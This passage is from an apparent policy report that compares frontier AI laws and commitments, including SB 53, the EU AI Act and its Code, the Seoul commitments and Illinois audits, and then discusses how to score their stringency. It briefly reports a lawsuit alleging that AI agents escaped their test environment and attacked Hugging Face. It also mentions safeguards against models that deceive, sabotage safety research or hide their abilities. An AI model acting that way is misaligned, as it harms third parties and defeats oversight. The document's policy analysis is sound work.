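The difference matters when breaking a rule is profitable. Suppose the company's framework promises four weeks of outside testing before each release, and the delay would cost $150 million in lost sales. Skipping the tests would save $149 million even if the Attorney General won the maximum penalty of $1 million for one violation. If skipping them also broke the AI Act, a fine of $600 million would make it unprofitable if the company thought the chance of being fined was above one in four. These calculations assume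 the maximum fine and ignore the company's reputation, which may matter more to it than a $1 million penalty.

They also leave out other laws. California's Unfair Competition Law allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, far less than SB 53 allows, but courts may count a violation for each person misled. A company that misled 400,000 customers could therefore face a maximum of $1 billion, though judges have wide discretion over the final amount. A comparison that lists only the penalties in AI laws could badly understate what a company risks by misleading the public in California.

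### Enforcement up to December 2026

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts. The Commission can ask a company to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. A company can be fined just for refusing to hand over documents or give access to its model. SB 53 gives California's agencies no comparable power to examine a model.

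A European fine within the first four months would have been surprisingly quick, because the Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings and hear its response. For models that were on the EU market before August 2025, developers also have until August 2027 to comply. It is too early to judge from the enforcement record how strict the Office will be.

California's law has been in force since January, and the first public accusation came within weeks. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had rated the model "high" risk for cybersecurity, the first to reach that level, at which its framework called for extra safeguards to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety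 research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them.

OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, meaning it could work independently for extended periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the point in the safety report released with the model. It had no definitive measure of long-range autonomy, so it relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

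The dispute shows how hard it can be to enforce a promise a company wrote for itself. A court would have to decide what the framework meant. It might also have to decide whether a safety report can clarify the framework or whether OpenAI should have published an amended version with a justification. SB 53 excuses false statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, but its penalty section has no such excuse for breaking a framework, so a reasonable misreading might still be a violation, though a less severe one.

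The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No public case under SB 53 seems to have followed.

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July, California opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena on OpenAI around the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The department said it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California laws. The state sued OpenAI on 16 November. The department's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of knowingly testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

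The caption of the California Attorney General's complaint against OpenAI cites the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance statute, and *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026) reports the same two claims. The suit does not list SB 53 as a legal basis, but SB 53 could still come up because the Unfair Competition Law lets the state sue over business practices that break other laws. SB 53 also expressly adds its duties to those in existing law, so complying with it would not protect OpenAI from either claim.

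There are plausible reasons for choosing the older laws. The complaint alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies, but SB 53 makes a policy binding only if it is part of the company's framework. Unless another part of the definition applies, a loss of control is a reportable incident under SB 53 only if it kills or injures someone. SB 53's penalty section provides only for money, while the complaint asks for an injunction (a court order to stop the conduct) and abatement (an order to remove the danger). Barmann describes the money sought as damages, but the complaint's title refers to civil penalties.

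OpenAI says it takes the problem seriously and that the suit singles it out for a challenge every major AI laboratory has identified. The court has not yet decided whether the allegations are true or whether nuisance law covers the testing of AI models. If the state wins, general laws with broad standards will have constrained OpenAI more than the statute written for frontier developers.

Some evidence about SB 53 will remain hidden because incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services, which receives these reports, must publish anonymised totals every year. The Attorney General must do the same for whistleblower reports. The totals will show how much information reaches the state, but probably not which companies it came from.

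### Audits in Illinois and California

An outside audit can find a breach that a company would not report. Illinois will require large developers to have one every year, starting from 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have no financial interest in the developer. The developer may not tie the auditor's payment to the findings.

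The auditor gets the materials reasonably necessary for the work, although the developer can insist that sensitive ones stay on its premises. The auditor's report must say whether the developer has substantially complied with the duties on frameworks and transparency reports. It must also explain any material deviation, recommend corrections and assess the developer's internal controls. Once the report arrives, the developer has 30 days to make public both a summary and a redacted version, which it must also send to the state.

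The audit covers the company's procedures, not the safety of its models, but it can still find serious problems. California alleges that OpenAI ignored its internal policies, missed signs that agents had escaped their test environment, and learned of the attack on Hugging Face only when Hugging Face told it. If a company's framework included similar monitoring promises, an Illinois auditor would have to check whether staff kept them. A yearly audit probably couldn't stop a two-and-a-half-day attack in progress, but it might reveal the weak monitoring beforehand.

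California considered compulsory audits but dropped them. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have delayed an audit requirement until 2030 to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Illinois plans to start in 2028. If there are too few qualified auditors by then, Illinois may get weak audits or have to wait.

California has since passed two laws about auditors. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, describes them:

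| Law | What it creates | Timing | Must developers have an audit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813 | A voluntary scheme in which the state credentials independent auditors | Criteria for choosing them due by 1 May 2027 | No |
| AB 1405 | A compulsory register of AI auditors, with rules on independence and reporting | Starts in 2029 | No |

SB 813 gives developers a reason to volunteer for audits, because if someone sues a company over harm from its AI, a court may treat the audit as relevant to liability, though not conclusive. A comparison should credit both laws for making audits more credible, but neither imposes a new duty on developers.

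That may change, because in September Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to speed up the audit laws and recommend policies on compulsory verification, auditors embedded in companies, emergency shutdown and wider incident reporting. The recommendations were due on 16 November, and Moses had not seen them published by the next day. Newsom's 18 November proposals for outside oversight and shutdown powers closely match the order's topics. New bills would have to pass the legislature and go to his successor, Xavier Becerra, and California laws normally take effect the following January. Until then, the order binds state agencies but not developers.

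Singer, Bateman and colleagues call California's approach "trust but verify" but accept that the state needs to strengthen its ability to evaluate models. SB 53 gives officials few means of checking companies' claims.

A proposed federal law would go further by requiring a federal centre to license independent organisations to audit the development of large models. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) describes the draft, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June. The commentary calls this more onerous than the EU's approach, where a manufacturer can declare that its own product complies. But self-declaration is part of the EU's rules for high-risk AI systems, such as hiring software. Frontier developers are subject to Article 55 and supervised by the AI Office, and those that sign the Code usually need outside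 evaluators as well. The comparison therefore does not show that the American proposal is stricter, though it might be.

### How trackers graded the Seoul signatories

No official body checks whether companies keep the Seoul commitments, so researchers and campaigners do it instead. The Midas Project, which made the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, also runs the Seoul Commitment Tracker, which grades companies. According to CSIS, Anthropic was the only leading developer to get better than a C.

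Some failures are easy to verify without a grade. Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework by the AI summit in France in February 2025. When SaferAI released its study that December, six signatories still had not done so, and their only penalty was being listed as companies without a framework.

Trackers have some influence, since a poor grade can embarrass a company, and the Midas Project's reading of OpenAI's framework made national news. But trackers choose their own grading scales and can use only public information. They can easily check whether a company has published a framework, but not whether it secretly cancelled a release because the risk was too high, which is the situation the most demanding Seoul promise covers. The grades also don't change the legal force of the commitments, which stays at level 1.

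### When a federal rule counts as equivalent

The three state laws require officials to compare safety rules before a developer can follow a federal rule in place of a state one. Morrison Foerster describes similar steps in each state. A state agency first designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document. The developer then declares that it will follow the federal text, and the state treats the developer as compliant for as long as it does so.

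In California, the Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal text that meets two conditions. Its requirements for reporting critical safety incidents must be "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's, and its purpose must be to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. A general federal rule on reporting cyberattacks might fail the second condition even if its deadlines were much shorter than the state's. The Office does not have to designate a text that meets both conditions, but it must revoke a designation if the text later stops meeting them.

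The Office does not need to compare legal force, because a developer that opts in and then breaks the federal text violates SB 53 and is subject to California's sanctions. Even voluntary federal guidance could therefore become binding on a company that chose to rely on it. The company can later withdraw its declaration, after which the state's own reporting rule applies again.

SB 53 does not define "substantially equivalent" or "stricter". Suppose a federal rule gives developers five days to report, covers stolen weights even if nobody is hurt, and leaves out models that deceive their developers:

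| Feature of the federal rule | Compared with California | Compared with New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Report within five days | Stricter than 15 days | Weaker than 72 hours |
| Covers stolen weights with no injury | Stricter | Stricter |
| Leaves out deceptive models | Weaker | Weaker |

If every part must match, the rule fails in all three states. If officials may balance its strengths against its weaknesses, California might well accept it while New York and Illinois reject it because its deadline is longer. A developer would then have to keep two reporting systems, which these clauses were meant to prevent. Checking each part separately is safer, because a wider rule on stolen weights does not help the state learn about a deceptive model.

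According to Morrison Foerster, California and New York accept federal substitutes only for incident reporting, while Illinois also accepts them for safety frameworks and audits. Equivalence is therefore harder to judge in Illinois. A federal rule might require licensed auditors to test models but let companies keep their frameworks secret. That rule would be stricter on safety but weaker on public scrutiny, so officials couldn't use a single measure of strictness to decide whether it was equivalent to the Illinois duty. They would have to decide which purpose the duty mainly serves.

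Morrison Foerster suggests that the clauses may also help the state laws survive. Courts sometimes find that a federal law displaces a state law even when the federal law does not say so, particularly where the two conflict. If a company can comply with the state law by following the federal rule, there is less conflict. The clauses would not help if Congress expressly overrode state law, as the draft by Obernolte and Trahan would. Federal law would then replace the state duties even if it were weaker, and no state official would compare the two.

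### Proving compliance with the AI Act by other means

A developer that has not signed the Code, such as Meta, must show "alternative adequate means" of complying with the Act. The Commission then compares the company's own practices with the duties in Article 55, rather than comparing two laws.

| | State equivalence clauses | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A state agency | The European Commission |
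| What it compares | A federal rule with a state duty | The company's measures with Article 55 |
| Test | Substantially equivalent or stricter | Adequate |
| What remains undefined | How to weigh stronger and weaker parts | How far the company may depart from the Code |
| If the test fails | The state rule still applies | The company may be in breach |

Among other criteria, Article 55 requires companies to evaluate models with standardised methods that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. It doesn't specify how many tests are enough or who must run them. The Act also sets no deadline for the Commission to assess a company's alternative way of complying and doesn't require the Commission to publish the result.

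The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 suggest that a company compare its measures with the Code's in a gap analysis, which is essentially a crosswalk. The guidelines also warn that companies that do not adhere to the Code may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about how they comply.

A company might offer its California framework and an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as its alternative to the Code. The gap analysis would probably show that neither required it to address harmful manipulation or use independent evaluators. The company could still comply with the law, because the legal test is Article 55 and the Code is only one way to meet it. It could argue that an internal testing team with better access to the model finds more problems than outsiders would, and the Commission would have to judge whether that was true.

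If the Commission accepts only measures nearly identical to the Code's, signing will be voluntary in name only, but if it accepts much weaker ones, current signatories will have a good reason to leave. The sensible test is whether an alternative controls the risk at least as well as the measure it replaces, though nobody can reliably measure that for several of the risks. Publishing the decisions would help later companies and show whether the Commission treated companies consistently.

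### Whether force matters more than content

One view is that legal force matters most, because companies drop voluntary promises when they become expensive. The Seoul record supports this, since six signatories missed a simple publication deadline by about ten months and Anthropic later removed its promise to pause unilaterally. On this view, even a modest statute is better than an ambitious promise, and it matters that only 22 percent of the provisions Schwab and colleagues found were in binding law in force.

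The opposing view is that an enforceable duty that requires little gives false assurance. A company could write a weak framework, follow it, pass the Illinois audit and truthfully tell customers that an independent auditor had found it substantially compliant with a state AI safety law. Many customers would take this to mean that the company's models were safe. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that SB 53 basically requires companies to adopt a plan of their choice and be honest about it.

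Each view is right about different duties. In incident reporting, the law specifies what to report and when, so legal force matters most. A company that has just lost control of a model has an obvious reason to keep quiet. A voluntary promise to report is weakest at that moment, and a larger penalty would make staying silent riskier.

A legislature that wants stricter safety frameworks should set minimum content for them before it raises the penalty, or at least do both together. Raising SB 53's maximum penalty to $600 million would not make a framework any stricter if the company has committed to almost nothing in it. It could even weaken the better frameworks, since a larger fine would give companies more reason to write vaguely.

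## Turning judgments into scores and testing them

SB 53 ranks higher than the Seoul commitments on legal force but lower on content, so anyone who builds an index has to decide which matters more. They do this by setting weights, the numbers that determine how much each component counts towards the total.

### What each number means

Each score needs an anchor, a written description of what a text must contain to earn it. The anchors and scores below are only illustrative. Discretion is scored in reverse, as specificity, so that a higher score always means a stricter text. Coverage is not scored because a text either applies to a given developer or does not, and that should be settled first.

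| Score | Content | Specificity | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing on the safety of models | Aims only | No sanction |
| 1 | The company writes and follows its own procedures | Names actions, but not how well or when | A certifier can withdraw a certificate |
| 2 | It must also take a stated measure, such as an outside audit | Settles some details, such as topics or deadlines | Guidance that officials expect companies to follow |
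| 3 | It must hold back a model whose risk exceeds a limit it sets itself | Settles most details | A breach is evidence of breaking a binding act |
| 4 | It must hold back a model whose risk exceeds a limit set in law | Settles nearly all details | A binding law with penalties |

The force column condenses the five levels of legal force described earlier. Both kinds of statute now get 4, which frees a score for guidance such as that issued by Japan's ministries.

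Each column should describe only one component. *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* (Franklin, 2026) scores 21 instruments, including the AI Act and Anthropic's safety framework, from 0 to 3 on each of 29 kinds of risk. It sensibly caps aspirational language at 1 to guard against generous reading. But a 3 requires both provisions against the risk and a way to enforce them, so the Seoul promise to withhold a dangerous model could never get more than 2, however firm its wording. A reader who saw the 2 couldn't tell whether the content was weak or the enforcement was missing.

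Franklin reports an average of 0.64 out of 3. Broad coverage raises an average like this more than depth on a single risk. A law that dealt fully with biological weapons and nothing else would average 0.10 across the 29 risks, while a declaration that mentioned every risk and required nothing would average 1.0.

### Weights and means

Here are the four documents scored on the illustrative anchors, with three ways of combining the scores:

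| | Content | Specificity | Force | Equal weights | Weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Code | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2.67 | 2.80 | 2.62 |
| SB 53 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2.33 | 1.50 | 2.00 |
| Seoul commitments | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1.33 | 2.30 | 0 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.33 | 1.20 | 1.26 |

Some of these scores are open to dispute. SB 53 gets a 2 for specificity because it sets reporting deadlines and the topics a framework must cover, but the Code leaves developers less discretion on stopping, outside evaluation and security. A coder who gave more weight to those duties might give the Code a 3.

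With equal weights, SB 53 scores one point higher than the Seoul commitments. Someone interested mainly in what companies have to do might instead give content a weight of 0.7, specificity 0.2 and force 0.1. SB 53 then scores 0.7 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.5 and the Seoul commitments score 2.3, so changing the weights alone reverses the order.

Both calculations use arithmetic means, which let a high score on one component make up for a low score on another. A geometric mean allows much less of this. For three equally weighted components, it is the cube root of the product of the scores, so the Code gets the cube root of 18, or 2.62. The Seoul commitments get zero because one of their scores is zero.

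There is a good argument for the geometric mean, because demanding content and legal force do little without each other. But if the Seoul commitments score zero for legal force, their geometric mean is also zero, which would imply that they don't constrain companies at all. That is hard to believe, since twelve companies had published safety frameworks under them before SB 53 took effect.

The zero also depends on where the scale starts. If the same anchors were numbered from 1 to 5, every arithmetic mean would rise by one and the rankings would stay the same. But the geometric mean for the Seoul commitments would rise from 0 to 2.0, not far below the 2.29 for ISO/IEC 42001.

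One remedy is to set a minimum value. In *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) used a geometric mean to combine how often federal documents mention a risk in a given sector with how thoroughly they treat it. To keep superficial treatment from reducing the whole score to zero, they set a floor of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and repeated the calculation with 0.05 as a check. Applying the same floors to force would give the Seoul commitments about 1.06 out of 4 with the higher floor and 0.84 with the lower. Both scores are more plausible than zero, but they depend on which floor the scorer chooses.

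### Rankings that hold under any weights

Some rankings don't depend on the weights. If one document scores at least as high as another on every component, no set of weights can rank it lower. The Code scores at least as high as the Seoul commitments and ISO/IEC 42001 on all three components, and SB 53 scores at least as high as ISO/IEC 42001. These three rankings also hold for the geometric mean. They would hold even if the step from 3 to 4 were much bigger than the step from 0 to 1, which is useful because the scores are only ordered labels and the steps between them may not be equal.

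The other three pairs depend on the weights. For the arithmetic mean, the conditions are simple:

| Pair | Who is ahead | Share of all possible weights |
|---|---|---|
| The Code and SB 53 | The Code, unless force weighs more than twice as much as content | The Code leads in 67% |
| SB 53 and Seoul | SB 53, unless the weight on content exceeds the weight on force by more than a third | SB 53 leads in 78% |
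| Seoul and ISO/IEC 42001 | Seoul, if content has more than a third of the total weight | Seoul leads in 44% |

The last column treats every combination of weights as equally likely. It shows how much a ranking depends on the weights, but not which document is stricter, because some combinations are much easier to defend than others. Few people would give legal force all the weight, for example.

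The earlier decision to score the Code separately from the AI Act can matter more than the weights. The Code gets 3 for force only because of that separation. If the two were scored as one regime, the combined entry would get 4. It would then score at least as high as SB 53 on every criterion, so no choice of weights could put SB 53 ahead. This applies only to companies that have signed the Code.

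A published index should therefore list the rankings that hold under any weights separately from those that depend on the weights chosen. Both lists are only as reliable as the scores. If a second coder gave ISO/IEC 42001 a 3 for specificity, SB 53 would no longer score at least as high as the ISO standard on every component.

### Whether two coders agree

Inter-coder agreement is how often people or models that score the same text independently give it the same score. Suppose two people mark 50 obligations as leaving the developer high or low discretion:

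| | Second coder: high | Second coder: low |
|---|---|---|
| First coder: high | 30 | 5 |
| First coder: low | 5 | 10 |

The two coders agree on 40 of the 50 obligations, a proportion of 0.80. Some of this agreement would be expected by chance. Each coder marks 70 percent of the obligations as high and the rest as low. If they assigned those marks at random, the probability that both would mark an obligation high would be 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and the probability that both would mark it low would be 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, giving an expected agreement of 0.58.

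Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It divides the agreement achieved beyond chance by the most that was possible beyond chance:

*κ* = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.52

The coders' results were therefore about halfway between random marking and a perfect score. This shows that they were responding to something in the texts, but the results aren't reliable enough to trust a small difference between two documents' scores.

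The same 80 percent agreement can come with a much lower kappa. If the coders had both marked 38 obligations high and only 2 low, with the other 10 again split evenly, chance agreement would be 0.76 and kappa only 0.17. This could happen when coding the American state laws, because most of their safety measures leave wide discretion, and two coders could agree most of the time just by marking nearly everything "high".

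Researchers can also check which obligations caused the disagreement. If most of the ten contain the word "appropriate", the coders probably need a clearer rule about qualifiers, but if they have nothing in common, the categories may be too vague. Researchers can then calculate the final ranking separately from each coder's scores and report any pair whose order differs between the two rankings as undecided.

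Kappa can't show that the coders are right. Two lawyers who learned the same mistaken reading of SB 53 would agree perfectly.

### A scoring framework for national regulation

In August 2026, Prabhakar, R S and colleagues published a more elaborate scheme for scoring whole countries, *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*. It has 25 criteria in five categories, covering safety, feasibility, scope, the rights of affected people, and social and economic effects. They designed it around the EU and seven countries, including China, Japan and the United States. The coder scores all of a government's official instruments together, as they stood on a stated date.

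The scale runs from 1 to 5:

1. A defined search finds no relevant provision.
2. The government acknowledges the issue but makes no specific commitment.
3. There is a concrete provision with important gaps.
4. Clear provisions cover the main points and how they operate.
5. Detailed provisions also specify who acts and by what procedure, with enforcement where relevant.

Before scoring, the coder fixes the list of instruments and the method of searching them, so that no one can add a favourable document after seeing a poor result. The coder must cite the provision behind each score and give a short reason. A text gets the highest anchor that it supports as a whole, so a single impressive clause is not enough for a 5.

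If the coder can't tell whether a provision exists, perhaps because nobody can find a reliable translation, the item is "not scorable". The calculation leaves it out and spreads its weight over the others. For example, if a criterion has four items and three score 4, 4 and 2 while the fourth is not scorable, the average is 3.33. If the coder had recorded the fourth as absent, the average would be 2.75. Leaving the item out is fairer to a country whose documents are hard to obtain, but it assumes that the missing item would have scored about the same as the rest. The framework therefore requires the coder to report what share of the items received a score.

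Each category gets 20 percent of the total by default. Researchers may use other weights if they declare them before scoring and also report the default result. This prevents them from adjusting the weights until the country they prefer ranks first.

Equal weights still give legal force oddly little influence on the overall score. In the only worked example, Prabhakar and colleagues score the EU's AI Act and South Korea's framework act at 5 for legal status, and Singapore's voluntary framework at 2. Legal status is one of at least four items under enforceability, which is one of six criteria in its category. Its weight is therefore at most 0.83 percent, and the three-point gap moves the overall score by no more than 0.025. A country could make its entire AI law voluntary and lose very little of its overall score through this item, although it would probably lose points on related ones, such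 as sanctions.

The total also includes policies to promote innovation and economic growth, so it doesn't measure how much a country constrains developers. The safety category and the enforceability criterion alone would be a better measure.

Nobody has published a full trial of the framework. Prabhakar and colleagues say that several evaluators must test it before anyone treats small differences in scores as meaningful. They recommend calculating agreement before the evaluators discuss their scores, and keeping the original scores afterwards. For two evaluators they suggest weighted kappa, which penalises a disagreement between 1 and 5 more than one between 1 and 2. Researchers have to specify the penalty in advance. On a five-point scale, a one-step disagreement counts a quarter as much as the largest possible one under linear weights, but only a sixteenth as much under quadratic weights.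 Evaluators who are often one step apart will therefore look more reliable with quadratic weights.

Many comparisons have only one rater. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, rated six governance arrangements, including the AI Act and the voluntary commitments of frontier laboratories, on six dimensions such as accountability and legitimacy. All 36 ratings, from "strong" to "failing", are one person's judgement. Rost flags the borderline ones, checks the overall pattern of ratings with and without the voluntary commitments, and calls for other raters to test it. Someone compiling a stringency index alone could do the same, and could also move each borderline score up or down to see whether the ranking changes.

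### The OECD's environmental index as an older model

Economists have been scoring the strictness of environmental rules for much longer. The OECD's Environmental Policy Stringency index, which Enrico Botta and Tomasz Koźluk introduced in 2014, rates countries from 0 to 6. The 2022 revision covers 40 countries from 1990 to 2020 and scores 13 policies in three equally weighted groups: market-based measures such as carbon taxes, direct limits such as caps on power-station emissions, and support for clean technology. A country without a given policy gets 0 for it. Otherwise the score depends on where its tax rate, emission limit or subsidy falls in the range found across countries and years.

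The index clearly defines a policy's stringency as the extent to which it puts a price on pollution, whether openly through a tax or indirectly through a limit. Most of its inputs have units, such as euros per tonne for a carbon tax, so they can be compared without anyone having to interpret the word "appropriate".

AI safety documents have a few quantities like this, such as reporting deadlines and maximum fines. An index built only from those would be easy to reproduce but would leave out the duties that matter most. For example, no unit exists for how much risk a developer may accept before release.

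Scoring by position in a range also needs many observations. Forty countries over 31 years provide up to 1,240 observations for each environmental policy, but a comparison of frontier AI rules may have about a dozen texts. One unusually strict new law would lower the relative position of all the others, even if they had not changed. Written anchors avoid this problem but require more judgement.

The environmental index counts subsidies for wind and solar power as stringency because they make polluting relatively less attractive. That reasoning doesn't apply to government subsidies for AI companies' computing power, which make dangerous models cheaper to build as well as safe ones.

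### Language models as coders

A language model can read hundreds of documents in the time a lawyer needs for one, so researchers have started to use models to compare them. *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives* (Semitsu, Kiribuchi and Zenitani, 2026) compares the research agenda of Britain's AI Security Institute with nine other policy documents. Five models compared each pair of documents under 15 headings, such as security and red-teaming, and rated their similarity from 0 to 5.

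The results varied substantially depending on the model used. Three AI safety researchers also scored two of the pairs. They mostly agreed with one another, but the models' scores differed from theirs by 1 to 2 points on average. Two people picking scores from 0 to 5 at random would differ by 1.9 points on average, so an error near 2 points would be little better than guessing. This comparison is rough because the real scores were probably not spread evenly.

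Another model had already extracted the relevant passages from each document, and all five models in the experiment used the same extracts. The human scorers worked from those extracts and from model-written summaries. The measured differences therefore leave out any mistakes in finding the passages, and finding them is some of the hardest work. However, the five models were open-weight and some were small, so the strongest current models might do better. Semitsu and colleagues recommend combining several models or taking a majority vote.

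The stated purpose of the scores is to measure similarity, not to rank policies. Two lax documents can score 5 if they are lax in the same way. A heading gets 0 whenever one of the documents has nothing under it, so you can't tell from a low score which document is weaker.

The largest project of this kind is the AI Governance Mapping project at MIT. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (Mylius, Slattery and colleagues, October 2025) describes a pilot that used documents from AGORA. According to CSET, which took part, the team compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents. They chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 and used it to classify more than 950 documents. The current version covers more than 1,000 documents as they stood on 23 March 2026 (MIT AI Risk Initiative, *AI Governance*). A systematic validation study is still under way.

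Six documents are too few to test the rarer categories. Hung and colleagues, who used the project's results for 684 American federal documents, found that only nine mentioned risks from several AI agents interacting. A random sample of six from that set would have about an 8 percent chance of including any of the nine. The pilot could therefore show that a model handled common topics well, but it could still provide almost no evidence about this one.

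The team has already found one bias, which the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Risk Subdomain* describes. The model tends to credit a document with covering a risk just because it contains language about governance. This could inflate the count for "governance failure", which 267 of the federal documents supposedly address, because the instructions say that a document counts only if it describes how governance might fail.

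Even if these scores were perfectly accurate, they would measure how thoroughly a document covers a risk, not how strict its requirements are. A document gets 1 if it doesn't mention a risk, 2 if it mentions the risk briefly, and 3 if it sets out explicit measures with clear procedures, typically in a paragraph or more. Whether the text is binding doesn't affect the score, so a voluntary guide with a page of suggestions could get 3 when a law that banned dangerous releases in a single sentence might well get 2.

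Hung and colleagues make this limit clear by describing their result as a measure of "documentary attention". Their set includes bills that Congress never passed. They found that experts rated finance extremely vulnerable to 17 of 24 AI risks, yet fewer than 30 percent of the documents on any broad area of risk mentioned the sector. This doesn't show that American banks face lax rules, because AGORA mostly leaves out general laws, and banks have to follow many of them.

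The MIT scores are still useful for starting a stringency comparison because they can show which documents cover a topic such as cyberattacks. To score strictness, a model would need narrower questions, such as who decides whether a safeguard is good enough, and it should quote the clause behind each answer. Human coders should then check a sample that includes many rare and difficult clauses. Publishing kappa for each component would show which ones the model scores unreliably, since it may be reliable on deadlines but poor on discretion.

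### Testing an index on successive drafts

Coders can agree closely and still measure the wrong thing. Testing validity requires pairs of texts whose order of stringency is already known, and drafting histories supply several. If legislators delete a duty and add nothing in exchange, the later text can't be stricter, so an index that scores it higher is invalid.

Most real drafts lose some duties and gain others, so the prediction should be for each component and not just for the total. The person running the test should write the predictions down before anyone scores the texts:

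| Change | Should fall | Should rise | Should stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 to SB 53 | Content and penalties | Public reporting on new models | Compute threshold |
| New York's RAISE Act, as passed to as amended | Limits on release, penalties | Public reporting, some coverage | Usual reporting deadline |
| SB 53 with its audit duty to SB 53 without it | Outside checks | Nothing | Everything else |
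| The Code's third draft to the final text | Protection of whistleblowers | No general prediction | The effect of merging commitments |

SB 1047 and SB 53 are the easiest pair to test. Gluck notes that SB 1047 originally banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also required annual outside audits and the ability to shut a model down completely. SB 53 has none of these requirements, so its content score should be much lower (1 compared with 4 on the illustrative anchors). Coders should score SB 1047 as if the governor had signed it. Otherwise the veto would reduce its legal force to nothing, and the test would reflect politics rather than the bill's requirements.

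New York's two texts are a harder test. The rewrite removed the ban on dangerous releases and the duty to use safeguards, cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, and narrowed incident reporting. The original would have required a report within 72 hours if thieves stole a model's weights in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt.

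But the rewrite also made the bill stricter in some ways. It lowered the casualty threshold from 100 people to about 50 and required smaller frontier developers to publish basic facts about new models. A sound index should show a large drop in the scores for content and legal force, along with smaller increases for these changes. If it scores the amended text as weaker on everything, the coders may have relied on news reports that the governor had weakened the bill.

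A table of ticks fails this test. These are the main subjects in Gluck's comparison charts:

| Measure | As passed | As amended |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Yes | Yes |
| Incident reports | Yes | Yes |
| Report on each new model | No | Yes |
| Ownership statement | No | Yes |
| Ban on dangerous releases | Yes | No |
| Whistleblower protection | No | No |
| **Total** | **3** | **4** |

The amended law scores higher because every tick counts the same. Under the illustrative anchors, the content score correctly falls from 4 to 1, but the force score doesn't reflect the cut in penalties because every statute with a penalty gets a 4. An index for comparing statutes with one another needs a finer scale for force.

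Versions of SB 53 with and without the audit duty should be the cleanest pair to compare, but legislators also cut the law's maximum penalty during drafting. A tester can isolate the audit duty by adding only that clause back to the final text. The clause should raise the score only slightly, because an audit of procedures doesn't stop a release. On the illustrative anchors, however, it raises content from 1 to 2 and SB 53's equal-weight score from 2.33 to 2.67, level with the Code. That increase is too large to be believable for a procedural audit.

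Counting commitments can mislead when scoring the Code. The third draft had 16 commitments on safety and security and the final text has 10, a fall of more than a third, but the drafters kept many of the duties and moved them into other commitments. That reorganisation should not affect the score in a sound index. The score should still reflect that the draft's separate commitment not to retaliate against whistleblowers became a mere example in the final text. We don't know in advance which text is stricter overall, so this pair can test the scores for individual clauses but not the total.

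Four pairs alone would be a weak test, even if the correct order of every pair were certain, because an index that ranked each pair at random would get all four right one time in sixteen. Predictions for each component make passing by chance much less likely. So do artificial pairs, in which the tester deletes one clause at a time from the same law and checks that the score never goes up.

Where possible, coders should also not know which draft they are scoring. Someone who remembers the veto of SB 1047 may score the bill on its reputation rather than its text. Removing names and dates helps with human coders, but a language model may still recognise the text and be influenced by commentary on it.

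Documents with identical text, such as the Indian and international editions of ISO/IEC 42001, should get the same score. Any gap between their scores is error, and its size shows which differences between other documents are too small to report.
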